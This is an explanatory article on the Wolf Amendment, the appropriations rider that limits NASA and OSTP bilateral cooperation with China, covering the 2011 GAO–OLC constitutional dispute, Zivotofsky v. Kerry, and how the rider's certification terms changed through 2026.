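# The Wolf Amendment and statutory limits on US government scientific cooperation with China

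## Spending riders and US–China science cooperation before 2011

The Wolf Amendment is a clause in the annual US spending laws that bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using their funds for bilateral work with China, unless an exception applies. Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, wrote the first version in 2011. Congress could cut off any agency's official work with China, on artificial intelligence or any other subject, by adding a similar clause to the law that funds that agency.

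### How Congress attaches conditions to money

The US Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff 2020), a legal survey by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research body, points out that the remarkable thing about Congress's access to the purse is that it is exclusive. An appropriation lets an agency take on a financial obligation, such as a contract or a salary, and draw on the Treasury to pay it. Congress normally passes twelve regular appropriations acts for each fiscal year, which begins on 1 October.

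Congress can direct an agency to spend money in a certain way, cap its spending on some purpose, or prohibit that spending. A policy condition attached to a spending bill is called an appropriations rider, and a prohibition usually begins with the words "none of the funds". This wording partly reflects House rules, which generally keep provisions that change existing law out of spending bills but allow limits on how a bill's own money may be used. A member who cannot write "this office shall not meet Chinese officials" into a regular spending bill can therefore write that none of the bill's funds may pay for such meetings. The effect is nearly the same, because almost everything an agency does requires spending, if only on staff salaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* surveys the rulings that have refined the line between changes to existing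 law and permitted limits.

An appropriations act supplies money for a particular year, so lawyers presume that its riders last only for that year unless a word such as "hereafter" makes them permanent. Supporters of a rider therefore usually have to get it into each new act. A president who opposes a single rider must either accept it or veto the whole spending act.

When Congress misses the 1 October deadline, as it often does, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions*, such a law typically identifies what it funds by referring to the previous year's acts, sets a rate of spending, and forbids new activities that the previous year's money did not cover. Because the agency's authority comes through the earlier acts, their conditions still apply, and a rider stays in force without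 a separate vote. The Congressional Research Service counted at least one continuing resolution in all but three of the 47 fiscal years from 1977 to 2023.

Some continuing resolutions run to the end of the fiscal year, and they can contain new provisions as well as old ones. The Wolf Amendment began as section 1340 of a full-year continuing resolution that became law on 15 April 2011. The same law carried over OSTP's budget from the 2010 act.

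### The Antideficiency Act and the bodies that interpret riders

Riders get their force from the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal officers and employees to make or authorise spending beyond the amount available in an appropriation. This central prohibition dates from 1870, when departments often spent a year's money in a few months and then left Congress to cover the shortfall. One congressman complained in 1905 that "we must pay or stop the running of the government".

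A rider triggers this rule by setting the amount available for the forbidden purpose at zero, so spending even one dollar on it is too much, no matter how much money is in the account. Stiff reports that the Justice Department and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that advises Congress on whether agencies spend lawfully, agree on this when the ban is in the same act that supplies the money, but disagree when it is in another law. The Justice Department looks only at the act that made the money available, whereas GAO counts a prohibition in any statute. On the Justice Department's reading, an official who broke a ban in a separate, permanent law would be acting illegally but would not be violating the Antideficiency Act. A yearly rider is in this respect stronger than a permanent law, and Wolf put the China ban in the same division of the 2011 act that funded NASA and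 OSTP.

The head of the agency must report a violation immediately to the President and Congress, with a copy to GAO. The responsible employee faces discipline that can include suspension without pay or dismissal and, if the violation was knowing and wilful, also risks a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both. But the Justice Department wrote in 2001 that nobody had sought criminal or civil penalties in the almost 95 years since Congress created them. In practice, officials risk a public report and damage to their careers, which is probably enough to make most agency lawyers cautious.

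GAO and the executive branch can reach opposite conclusions about whether a violation has taken place. Armstrong (2011), a senior GAO lawyer, described GAO's procedure to a House subcommittee in his testimony, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Committees, members of Congress and agency officials can ask GAO for a legal opinion. GAO collects facts and arguments from the agency, applies the statute and publishes the result. It does not consider whether the statute is constitutional. GAO gives a law passed by Congress and signed by the President "a heavy presumption in favor of constitutionality" and applies it as written until a federal court rules otherwise.

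The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a unit of the Justice Department, advises the executive branch on whether spending conditions are constitutional. The executive branch accepts that Congress may refuse to fund a programme altogether, but argues that Congress cannot use a condition on money it has already granted to take from the President a power that it could not take by direct command. The Attorney General reasoned this way in 1933 about a rider that made tax refunds depend on a congressional committee's approval. OLC has applied the argument to diplomacy since at least 1990. It did so again in 2009, after Congress tried to stop the State Department from sending delegations to United Nations bodies chaired by countries that support terrorism, and concluded that the President alone chooses who represents the United States. The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement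 of OSTP with China* (2011) holds that agencies may disregard conditions that violate this limit on Congress's power.

GAO can find that a rider touching diplomacy binds an agency while OLC finds it partly void, as happened within six months of the first China ban. A court could settle the matter, but such cases seldom get that far, and the Supreme Court has interpreted the Appropriations Clause in relatively few cases. The statutes that let GAO sue cover records that an agency withholds and money that the executive branch will not release, but not money that an agency has spent on something forbidden. The Justice Department, which includes OLC, would handle any prosecution, and an official who follows OLC's written advice presumably faces little risk of being charged.

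### The 1979 agreement and the work beneath it

The cooperation that Wolf wanted to stop rested on an agreement that the United States and China signed on 31 January 1979. It was an executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, does not need a Senate vote. Both governments agreed to encourage contacts between their agencies, universities and other institutions, and to let those bodies make their own agreements. The 1979 agreement ran for five years at a time unless the parties agreed otherwise, and they have extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024.

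The agreement required each side to name an executive agent to coordinate its share of the work, and designated OSTP as the American one. It also set up a US–PRC Joint Commission on Scientific and Technological Cooperation to plan and monitor the joint work. By 2011, according to the Justice Department, the Joint Commission managed numerous protocols and memoranda between US agencies and Chinese government bodies on agriculture, energy, health, the environment, earth sciences, marine research and nuclear safety. In 2010 the two governments added a Dialogue on Innovation Policy, where officials compared ways of promoting innovation and argued over the barriers that each country's policies created for the other's companies.

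Wolf's clause named only OSTP and NASA, so the agencies responsible for farming, health or energy could go on working with their Chinese counterparts. But OSTP, which was supposed to coordinate their work under an agreement still in force, could not spend money on doing so.

NASA's dealings with China were modest. *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* (Kulacki, 2013) describes an agreement on space geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape, rotation and gravity from orbit, which the two sides signed in 1997 and renewed in 2010. NASA also coordinated Earth-observation data on the Himalayas with the Chinese Academy of Sciences through a research centre in Nepal, according to Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA*. Both activities stopped after the 2011 ban, although neither involved rockets or astronauts, the subjects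 that worried Congress.

### From the Cox report to a certification rule

That worry goes back to the late 1990s. In May 1999 a Republican-led House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report on China's acquisition of American technology. It alleged that Chinese intelligence had stolen design information on thermonuclear weapons, and that American satellite makers, who were launching their products on Chinese rockets, had passed on know-how that could improve Chinese missiles. As SpacePolicyOnline's *Bolden's Trip to China Provokes Congressional Concern* recounts, the findings led to a ban on exporting satellites with any US components to China for launch, and suspicion of China's motives for cooperating in space lasted long afterwards.

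Congress added a rule for NASA in the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2000*. The NASA Administrator must certify to Congress that any cooperative agreement with China or a Chinese company on spacecraft, launch systems or scientific and technical information will not harm the US launch industry or improve China's missile or launch capabilities, even through indirect technical benefits. The certification is due at least 15 days before the agreement. This requirement is permanent law and remains in *Title 51, Chapter 307* of the U.S. Code.

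The rule allows cooperation under certain conditions and applies only to agreements, not to talks, visits or planning. A dispute arose over this gap in 2010.

### NASA's approach to China in 2010 and Wolf's response

In November 2009 President Barack Obama and the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, issued a joint statement in Beijing that called for a dialogue on human spaceflight and reciprocal visits by the heads of their space programmes. Wang Wenbao, who ran China's Manned Space Engineering Office, came to the United States in April 2010 and said China looked forward to working with the Americans on crewed missions. NASA's Administrator, Charles Bolden, planned a return visit to China for 16 to 21 October.

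Wolf was then the senior Republican on the House subcommittee that funds NASA, and he learned of the trip from the press. On 5 October he wrote to Bolden that NASA had "no business cooperating with the Chinese regime on human spaceflight". Bolden (2010) replied three days later that the visit would be introductory, with no specific proposals, and that nobody would convey technical, operational or strategic information that was not already public. He said the Chinese hosts had offered access to human spaceflight facilities that they had never shown to earlier Administrators, and that the welcome NASA gave a Chinese delegation in return would depend on how open they were. He also said NASA would comply with the certification rule of 2000 for any resulting agreement.

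In the letter *Will Bolden Brief Congress* (Culberson, 2010), Representative John Culberson of Texas and other members of Congress complained of short notice and little information. They opposed any cooperation between NASA and China, and they wanted the names and titles of the Chinese officials Bolden met.

Wolf explained his reasons most fully in two statements from 2011. In *Wolf Statement at U.S.-China Commission Hearing on Military and Civil Space Programs*, from May 2011, he stressed that the People's Liberation Army led the Chinese space programme, that Chinese hackers had attacked his office computers, and that China's aerospace industry had supplied missile technology to Iran and North Korea. He also argued that the United States had little to learn in exchange. Physics Today's *US spending bill prohibits some US-China collaborations* (2011) quotes him as saying that "we have nothing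 to gain" from dealing with China.

Human rights mattered at least as much to Wolf. Wolf (2011), in *On the Consequences of Sharing American Technology with China*, recalled a 1991 visit to Beijing Prison Number One, where the authorities said they were holding about 40 protesters from Tiananmen Square. He left with a pair of socks that the prisoners had made for export. He also raised forced labour, organs taken from executed prisoners, jailed bishops and Tibetan monks who had set themselves on fire. In October 2010, after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize, Wolf wrote to Bolden a second time and cited the treatment of Liu's wife.

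The two arguments support bans of different breadth. If the danger is that technology leaks, export controls and the 2000 certification rule target that danger, and a geodesy project with open data poses little threat. Wolf's statements offer plenty of evidence of Chinese hacking and arms sales but no case in which technology reached China through a NASA or OSTP exchange. If the objection is to rewarding a repressive government with official partnership, even a dinner is objectionable, whether or not anything leaks. The breadth of the clause fits the second argument better.

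Wolf also complained that the administration had told Congress very little about the agreements under discussion. He said that John Holdren, the director of OSTP, had spent 21 days in China on three trips in a single year, more than in any other country. Wolf saw further cause for complaint in January 2011, when Obama gave a state dinner for Hu while Liu was in prison and, by Wolf's account, committed the United States to further cooperation in space. On 19 January Holdren also signed a protocol that extended the 1979 agreement to April 2016.

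By then Republicans had won the House, and Wolf chaired the subcommittee that wrote the budgets of NASA and OSTP. He put his clause into the full-year continuing resolution that spring. He later said that negotiators from both parties had accepted it. Obama signed the resolution into law.

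## 2011: the first ban and the dispute over whether it binds the White House

Section 1340(a) contained the ban, and section 1340(b) applied the same limit to hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA. Three weeks after Obama signed the law, OSTP held talks with a Chinese minister anyway. GAO concluded that OSTP had broken the law, but OLC found the law unconstitutional so far as it forbade those talks.

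### What section 1340 forbade

Subsection (a) began with the words "None of the funds made available by this division". The division financed nearly every civilian department for the rest of the fiscal year, so the limit covered far more money than the budgets of NASA and OSTP. However, it only barred using that money "for" NASA or OSTP to do the forbidden things. The State Department could therefore keep talking to Beijing at its own expense, but it could not pay for OSTP to join. The clause did not cover private or foreign money, but this helped little because a federal official still draws a federal salary on a trip that a Chinese host pays for.

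Under section 1340, an official could not "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" a joint programme. Bolden had been able to go to China in 2010 because the law then required a certification only for an actual agreement. Section 1340 closed that gap by also covering earlier stages such as planning.

Those verbs apply to a "bilateral policy, program, order, or contract of any kind" under which the agency would work with China "bilaterally in any way". Read literally, this forbids work on a joint policy or programme, and it is not obvious that a conversation or a dinner is either of those. OSTP never argued for this narrow reading. The phrases "of any kind" and "in any way" favour a broad one. Wolf also described the clause broadly, saying on the House floor the day before Obama signed the law that it prohibited the two agencies from participating in bilateral cooperation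 with China.

The ban's main limit was that it covered only "bilateral" work, so NASA and OSTP could still join work with three or more parties, even if China was one of them. *Efforts to Transfer America's Leading Edge Science to China* (2011), the transcript of a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing that November, records Bolden's assurance that NASA staff still took part in bodies such as the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The ban applied to bilateral work of any size and made no exception for earthquakes or epidemics.

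Congress defined neither "China" nor "Chinese-owned company". It set no minimum shareholding for a company to count as Chinese-owned and did not distinguish state firms from private ones. It was also unclear whether the ban covered universities, since they are not companies and a state university may or may not be part of "China".

The ban allowed an activity only if a law enacted after 15 April 2011 "specifically authorized" it, so neither the 1979 agreement nor the 1976 act that created OSTP could provide an exemption. No official could lift the ban by certifying that a project was harmless, as the NASA Administrator could under the 2000 rule. Later versions of the text added that option.

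Subsection (b) covered "the hosting of official Chinese visitors" at facilities "belonging to or utilized by" NASA, so it also applied to sites that NASA used but did not own. No equivalent restriction applied to OSTP. The subsection's most likely target was the return visit that NASA expected after Bolden's trip.

NASA interpreted the ban as broadly as possible. According to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* (2011), NASA stopped receiving satellite-navigation and laser-ranging data from stations in China and refused requests for joint activities even when another agency would have paid. It also cancelled any staff or contractor travel that might be seen as starting cooperation, and adopted a presumption of denial for visits by Chinese government representatives. The same sentence of the law covered OSTP, which took the opposite approach.

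### The meetings of 6 to 10 May

The first meeting was the Innovation Dialogue, a forum on innovation policy that the two governments had set up in 2010. On 6 May Holdren opened and closed the session, sat on its panels and met Wan Gang, China's minister of science and technology. The agenda covered market access, technology transfer, standards, intellectual property and government intervention. OSTP later told GAO that one aim was to persuade China to drop procurement and intellectual property policies that discriminated against foreign companies.

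On 8 May OSTP hosted a dinner for the Chinese dignitaries. The guest list had six Americans and six Chinese, and some staff from other agencies also came. On 9 and 10 May Holdren joined the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a much larger event. The Secretaries of State and the Treasury chaired it for the United States, and a vice premier and a state councillor chaired it for China. The agenda included trade, military relations, energy and customs. Holdren spoke many times, including on joint work in climate science.

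OSTP put the cost of the whole week at about $3,500, which covered the dinner and the time of nine employees. The disputed spending was roughly 0.05 per cent of its $6.6 million budget that year.

Wolf asked GAO for a legal opinion on 11 May, the day after the talks ended. He was angry about the meetings and about Holdren's recent appearance before his subcommittee. He told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that Holdren had discussed how OSTP would carry out section 1340 without mentioning any plan to disregard it. Wolf said a letter arrived the day after that appearance. On 16 May Holdren set out the constitutional objection in a letter to the Speaker of the House.

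### GAO's reasoning

GAO issued its opinion, B-321982, on 11 October 2011, and Armstrong attached it to his testimony three weeks later. GAO reasoned that the plain meaning of a statute controls where its words are clear, and that section 1340 clearly barred OSTP from using its money to participate, collaborate or coordinate bilaterally with China in any way. GAO's summary of the clause omits the words "policy, program, order, or contract", where an argument for a narrower reading would have started. But OSTP did not deny that it had done what the clause prohibited, so GAO did not need to defend its reading. GAO listed Holdren's part in the two dialogues, the staff work and the dinner, and noted that OSTP had pointed to no later law authorising them.

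OSTP's only defence was that the clause, as applied to these events, intruded on the President's powers. GAO followed its usual practice and declined to judge that argument. It knew of no court that had reviewed section 1340, and OSTP had mentioned no lawsuit.

GAO concluded that OSTP had violated the Antideficiency Act and had to report the violation, because a rider leaves no money for what it forbids. OLC took the same general view of riders, so the two offices disagreed only about the constitutional question, which GAO had refused to discuss.

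GAO's finding does not rebut OLC's memorandum, although Wolf told the November hearing that it "rebuts" it. Armstrong testified that GAO had not looked specifically at OLC's arguments, and that he had never worked on a constitutional question of this kind in about two decades of appropriations law. GAO would have reached the same finding about a rider that restricted the President's diplomacy more directly.

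### OLC's reasoning

OLC's opinion of 19 September 2011 answered written questions that OSTP's general counsel, Rachael Leonard, had sent on 2 June, after the meetings. OLC said the opinion confirmed advice it had already given. OLC argued that the President's power over diplomacy covers his choice of representatives and the staff work that supports them, and then considered how a funding condition affects that power.

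OLC accepted that Congress has broad powers in foreign affairs, including over war, foreign trade, foreign aid and immigration, and that its use of them has sometimes limited a president's options. But it held that the President alone decides when talks with other governments happen, what they cover and what they are for. It based this on Article II of the Constitution, under which the President makes treaties, appoints ambassadors and receives foreign ones. It also cited Supreme Court remarks about his leading role, and a long series of veto messages, signing statements and its own earlier opinions.

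OLC argued that the President therefore also chooses who speaks for him. The 1979 agreement had named OSTP as the American agent, and Holdren, a distinguished scientist, was also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. That title is optional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2012), Obama gave it to Holdren, but George W. Bush never gave it to his own OSTP director. OLC thought that sending someone of Holdren's rank was a diplomatic signal of how seriously the United States took the subject, and that barring him from taking part would deprive the President of that signal.

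The power to negotiate would be of little use without staff, travel, interpreters and meeting space, so OLC concluded that the President controlled these too, along with preparatory work and small gifts and meals for visiting delegations. It cited a 1990 remark by Justice Byron White rejecting the idea that Congress could impair the President's pardon power by denying him money for pen and paper.

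OLC treated the spending condition like a direct order from Congress, for the reason it had given in its 2009 opinion on United Nations delegations. Its conclusion, however, covered only money that Congress had "otherwise appropriated", and OLC assumed without checking that OSTP's general funds were available for expenses such as receptions. OSTP's allowance for official receptions was $2,500 a year. If Congress had removed that allowance for all countries, OLC's opinion would not have justified paying for the dinner.

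On this basis OLC told OSTP that Holdren could continue co-chairing the Joint Commission and the Innovation Dialogue and could speak at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. He could also meet Chinese officials and experts about emergencies such as the nuclear accident then under way in Japan.

### Diplomacy and implementation

OLC treated only the unconstitutional applications of the clause as severed and left the rest in force. Congress could still bar spending on non-diplomatic work and restrict the implementation of agreements that the two governments had already negotiated.

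The opinion's example is energy efficiency. If OSTP and China agreed on efficiency targets, Congress could refuse to fund OSTP's participation in a conference where American businesses work out how to meet them. But if OSTP prepared for the next round of talks by studying how well the agreement had worked, the study would be part of diplomacy and Congress could not prohibit it. In OLC's view, therefore, whether Holdren could do follow-up work after a meeting depended on whether that work was part of diplomacy.

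The distinction works for clear cases, and it leaves Congress more control than the headlines of 2011 suggested. A joint experiment, a data exchange between laboratories or a grant to a research team looks like implementation, at least once the governments have agreed to it. Congress would then control most of what scientists mean by cooperation. The opinion addressed only OSTP's questions and contained no instruction for NASA to resume its geodesy work. The same distinction would matter for any rider on AI cooperation.

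The line between negotiation and implementation is hard to draw when officials check whether the other side is keeping its word. The Innovation Dialogue had a working group of experts from American and Chinese companies and universities, and part of its job was to monitor on the ground whether China was observing its commitments. Holdren told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that Beijing had agreed to let a joint team go into provinces and cities to see whether local officials were obeying new instructions from the central government, and he compared this to on-site verification in arms control. Such monitoring could easily be seen as implementation, but OLC allowed OSTP staff to support the group so far as it gave policymakers the information they needed for talks with China. Since almost any monitoring can inform the next meeting, a determined agency could interpret this permission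 very broadly.

### Why foreign investment review fell outside the clause

OSTP also sits on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the group of agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The committee can make a buyer sign an agreement that reduces the risk. If the buyer is Chinese-owned, that agreement might count as a "contract" with a Chinese-owned company.

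OLC resolved this by interpreting the statute, without relying on the Constitution. In its view, section 1340 covers only undertakings that are both bilateral and in some sense cooperative. Reviewing and investigating a purchase is not cooperation. Neither is setting conditions on it, because the United States is then regulating the buyer, who accepts the terms to get the deal. Under the opposite reading, a law that Wolf wrote out of distrust of China would, oddly, have excluded one agency from screening Chinese investments.

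The same reading could have helped OSTP somewhat in the main dispute. During part of the Innovation Dialogue, Americans pressed China to give up policies that hurt American firms, and OSTP might have argued that this was bargaining rather than collaboration. The argument would not have covered the climate session, and perhaps not the dinner. Neither OSTP nor OLC made it, possibly because OLC wanted a ruling that would protect all of OSTP's contacts with China.

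### Objections to OLC's view

The criticism that drew the most notice was about who decides whether such a law binds the White House. In Lawfare's *More on Executive Disregard of Federal Statutes*, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who led OLC in 2003 and 2004, quotes the journalist Charlie Savage and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman. Savage had pointed out that the Supreme Court had never struck down such a law, and that when one administration asserts a power in a memorandum, the next can cite it as precedent. Ackerman called the practice "a bipartisan project of executive aggrandizement", in which government lawyers build on one another's work without a judge.

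Goldsmith replied that the President's duty to execute the laws includes the Constitution, so he may disregard a statute that violates it. He noted that none of the critics Savage quoted had shown that OLC was wrong about Article II. He added that all three branches tend to interpret their own powers generously, and that Congress has plenty of ways to push back when the executive branch acts openly, as it had here. Robert Chesney, another law professor, also thought OLC was right, but *Exclusive Presidential Power to Select Diplomatic Agents* (Chesney 2011) points out two omissions in the opinion. It did not cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), which presidents usually invoke to claim broad powers in foreign affairs. It also did not apply Justice Robert Jackson's test from the steel seizure case of 1952, under which a president's power is weakest when he defies a statute, and he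 can prevail only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

At the hearing Dana Rohrabacher, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, pointed out that Obama had signed the law without objecting to the clause. Presidents often record constitutional doubts in a statement when they sign a bill, and Armstrong confirmed that Obama's statement on this law did not mention section 1340. Armstrong would not infer from this that Obama accepted the clause. The inference would be weak, since a president cannot give up the powers of the office by signing a bill. Russ Carnahan, the senior Democrat, favoured cooperation with China but said the administration should work with Congress to comply with spending laws, whatever it thought of a provision.

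OLC's argument seems weakest on the President's choice of agents. Section 1340 did not stop the United States from talking to China about science. OLC itself noted that the American embassy in Beijing had several officials who worked mainly on science and technology cooperation, and the Secretary of State could have led every session in May. The clause kept the President from using one office for such talks, an office that Congress created in 1976 and whose director the Senate confirms. OLC answered that the President has absolute discretion over his representatives. If so, Congress could not stop a president from sending the Weather Service to negotiate. OLC may be right, but it relied chiefly on its own opinions and earlier presidents' objections, and it cited no court ruling that decided the point.

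GAO presumes that a signed law is valid. This is a sensible rule for an auditor that works for Congress, but it does not establish whether the clause is valid.

### *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* and the courts

The Supreme Court came closest to answering the question four years later, in a case about passports. A 2002 law let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth. The State Department refused to apply it, because the United States then took no position on which country had sovereignty over the city. The parents of Menachem Zivotofsky, a boy born there, sued on his behalf.

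In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court used Jackson's test and put the case in the category where the President's power is weakest, but still ruled for him. It held that he alone decides which foreign states and governments the United States recognises, and that Congress could not make him contradict that decision in a passport. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. The ruling weakens Savage's point that the courts had never backed the executive branch in such a conflict. The majority also described the President as having the sole power to negotiate treaties and stressed that he can conduct delicate and secret contacts in a way that Congress cannot. OLC could fairly cite all of this in support of Holdren's meetings.

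The government had also claimed exclusive presidential authority over diplomatic relations in general, relying on *Curtiss-Wright*. The Court declined to endorse that claim, which is very close to the premise of OLC's 2011 opinion. The majority said that *Curtiss-Wright* did not reach that far and that it was enough to decide the question of recognition. It also pointed out that much of foreign policy needs Congress. For example, a president could not build an embassy abroad unless Congress provided the money.

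The passport law also forced the executive branch to make a statement that contradicted its policy, whereas section 1340 kept one office silent and left the President and the State Department free to speak. A judge might see section 1340 as the smaller intrusion. But the recognition of states seldom comes up, while governments talk to each other every day, so a ban on talks could hamper a president more.

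The decision probably supports OLC's central argument that Congress may not forbid the President's chosen envoy to negotiate. It offers much less support for OLC's other claims, such as those about the dinners, the experts' group and the absolute freedom to pick any agency, because they rest on the general power over diplomacy that the Court refused to recognise. It does not affect OLC's concession about implementation.

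A court may never apply any of this to a ban on science cooperation. Goldsmith wrote in 2011 that courts could not review OLC's conclusion in this case, referring to the doctrine that courts leave some political questions to the other branches. The Supreme Court narrowed that obstacle in 2012, when it held in an earlier round of the Zivotofsky case that courts can decide whether a statute intrudes on the President's powers in foreign affairs. The harder problem is finding someone who can sue. Zivotofsky could sue because the State Department had denied him a right under the passport law, but Section 1340 gave private people no rights, and those outside the government could not easily claim an injury from Holdren's dinner.

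### Wolf's response and the budget cut

With no court likely to rule on the dispute, Wolf wrote to Attorney General Eric Holder in the week of GAO's opinion, asking him to withdraw the OLC memorandum and hold Holdren "to full account" under the Antideficiency Act. SpacePolicyOnline's *Rep. Wolf Ups the Ante on OSTP's China Activities* reports that Wolf also wrote to Holdren, complaining that neither Holdren nor the White House lawyers had called him back as promised.

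Holdren filed the report that the Antideficiency Act requires. It reached GAO on Monday 31 October, two days before the hearing, and Rohrabacher remarked on the timing. In four or five pages, Holdren summarised the Justice Department's advice and disagreed with GAO. Armstrong said the report still met the requirement, because the purpose of such a report is to put the matter before Congress, which can then decide what to do.

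The hearing on 2 November did not resolve the legal dispute. Holdren said that he was a scientist and could not debate the Constitution, and that the Justice Department had told him its opinion bound him even where GAO disagreed. The White House had asked for a Justice Department lawyer to appear, but Holdren understood that the committee had refused. Rohrabacher replied that he would probably have agreed to the request if he had known about it. As a result, no Justice Department lawyer defended the opinion at the hearing.

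Congress could put more pressure on OSTP by cutting its budget, which it was free to do even on OLC's theory. In July Wolf's side of the House Appropriations Committee proposed $3 million for the coming year, less than half of the $6.6 million OSTP then had. Physics Today quotes the committee's explanation that OSTP's "disregard" for the ban showed "a lack of respect for the policy and oversight roles of the Congress". The Senate passed $6 million on 1 November, with no language on China. A week later the American Association for the Advancement of Science urged the negotiators to reject the House figure, warning that the cut would damage the government's ability to coordinate its research.

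*Appropriators cut OSTP budget by one-third, spare James Webb Space Telescope* (Physics Today, 2011) reports that negotiators settled on $4.5 million for OSTP, halfway between the two proposals. The $2.1 million cut was 600 times what OSTP had spent on the May meetings. The negotiators also loosened the ban itself.

The cut was meant to punish OSTP, not to save money. Chemistry World's *Office of Science and Technology Policy has its funding cut* reports that Dan Scandling, an aide to Wolf, contrasted it with the increases that Wolf and other Republicans had won for science agencies. The National Science Foundation alone gained $173 million. Many of OSTP's roughly 90 staff were on loan from other agencies or outside institutions, which reduced the effect of the cut. NASA Watch's *Congress Slashes Budget of White House Science Office*, quoting the news service of the journal *Science*, reports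 that the office expected no layoffs, though its spokesman, Rick Weiss, spoke of "real consequences" for its operations.

Holdren and Wolf settled their dispute the next spring. According to Physics Today's *Congressman and White House science adviser settle rift over China policy* (2012), Holdren agreed to give 30 days' notice of any bilateral meeting and promised to protect American interests when sharing information or technology. He kept his meetings, and Wolf got the advance warning that the administration had not given him in May 2011. The 2013 spending bill granted OSTP the full $5.85 million it had requested.

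## 2012 to 2026: how the ban's wording changed and what it says now

The looser ban that negotiators agreed on in November 2011 became law on November 18, sixteen days after the House hearing. Section 539 of the fiscal 2012 spending act, *112th Congress Public Law 55*, repeated the prohibition on NASA and OSTP but let either agency go ahead with a bilateral activity if it certified that there was no risk of passing sensitive technology, data or other information to China or a Chinese-owned company. The agency had to send the certification to the House and Senate Appropriations Committees at least 14 days in advance and describe the activity's purpose, main participants, place and time.

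Under this version, OSTP could probably have lawfully held its May 2011 dinner if it had told Wolf's committee two weeks in advance. The Innovation Dialogue would have been harder to certify because its agenda included technology transfer.

### Changes from 2013 onwards

Obama signed the next version on 26 March 2013 as section 535 of U.S. Congress's *113th Congress Public Law 6*. Congress lengthened the notice period from 14 to 30 days, the period Holdren had promised Wolf the previous spring. It also told agencies to include the agenda in their description, and it added a second test requiring that the activity not involve knowing dealings with officials whom the United States had found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

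The two tests match Wolf's two arguments against cooperation, but the human rights test is much narrower than his objection because it rules out only particular people.

After 2013, Congress gave the FBI a part in certification. Section 516 of the 2013 act offered a model, since it already required several agencies to consult the FBI or another suitable body about the risk of Chinese spying before buying computer systems. For several years the rider also named the National Space Council, a White House body chaired by the Vice President. News reports still differ on which agencies the ban covers, but the 2026 act names only NASA and OSTP.

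| Fiscal year | Section | What the agency must certify | Notice to Congress | Role of the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1340 | No certification possible | None | None |
| 2012 | 539 | No risk of transferring sensitive technology or data | 14 days | None |
| 2013 | 535 | The same, plus no knowing dealings with officials tied to human rights violations | 30 days | None |
| 2026 | 526 | As in 2013 | 30 days | Advises beforehand and receives the certification |
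| 2027 (House bill) | 526 | As in 2013 | 30 days | As in 2026 |

### The 2026 text, clause by clause

The current wording is in Section 526 of H.R. 6938, which became law in January 2026. The section has four subsections, and the bill's text appears in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

Subsection (a) keeps the 2011 ban, with the same six verbs and the phrase "bilaterally in any way", but it now covers less money. It applies to funds "made available by this Act", and section 3 of the law limits those words to the division in which they appear. That division funds the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA, the National Science Foundation, OSTP and some smaller bodies. Money that Congress gives the State Department in a separate act is therefore outside the ban. This is not much of a loophole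 because, as with private or foreign money in 2011, staff salaries still come from covered funds. Other rules also limit how much one agency may add to another's budget.

The ban does not apply to activities "specifically authorized by a law enacted after the date of enactment of this Act". Congress passes a new act each year, so the date changes each year. If Congress had authorised a joint project in June 2026, NASA could have relied on that law for the rest of the fiscal year, but an identical rider in a 2027 act would end the exemption unless Congress authorised the project again.

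Subsection (b) bars the use of the act's funds "to effectuate the hosting of official Chinese visitors" at facilities that NASA owns or uses. In 2012 and 2013 Congress wrote this as an extension of subsection (a), but it is now a separate prohibition. It does not contain the word "bilateral", so, read literally, it covers a Chinese official who comes to a NASA centre for a meeting of twenty countries, even though subsection (a) would allow NASA to take part in the same meeting elsewhere.

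Congress has still not defined "China" or "Chinese-owned company". According to *NASA Restrictions*, UC Riverside's guide for its researchers, NASA's procurement guidance takes "China" to mean the People's Republic of China and "Chinese-owned company" to mean any company that the People's Republic owns or that is incorporated under Chinese law. The definition may therefore cover an American manufacturer's subsidiary in Shanghai but not a California firm owned by a private Chinese investor.

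Under the exception in subsection (c), the agency must certify that the activity will "pose no risk of resulting in the transfer of technology, data, or other information" that has "national security or economic security implications". A low risk is not enough. Almost any technical conversation carries some chance of transferring useful information, so an official who signs this statement is either confident that the agenda is harmless or interpreting "no risk" loosely. "Economic security" is also vaguer than national security and could cover commercially valuable methods that no export rule controls.

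The human rights test is easier to meet. It covers only "knowing interactions" with officials whom the United States has already determined to be involved in human rights violations, so a NASA scientist who unknowingly meets such an official does not break it. Congress did not specify what kind of determination counts. The clearest case would be an official under US sanctions for human rights abuses, such as those the Treasury Department imposed on several officials in Xinjiang in 2020. An official with a bad reputation but no formal finding against him would not count.

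The agency certifies "after consultation with" the FBI, so it must consult the FBI but does not need its approval. However, an agency that certified "no risk" against the FBI's advice would have trouble justifying that to the committees. The clause does not name the official who has to sign, whereas the 2000 rule on NASA agreements puts the duty on the Administrator.

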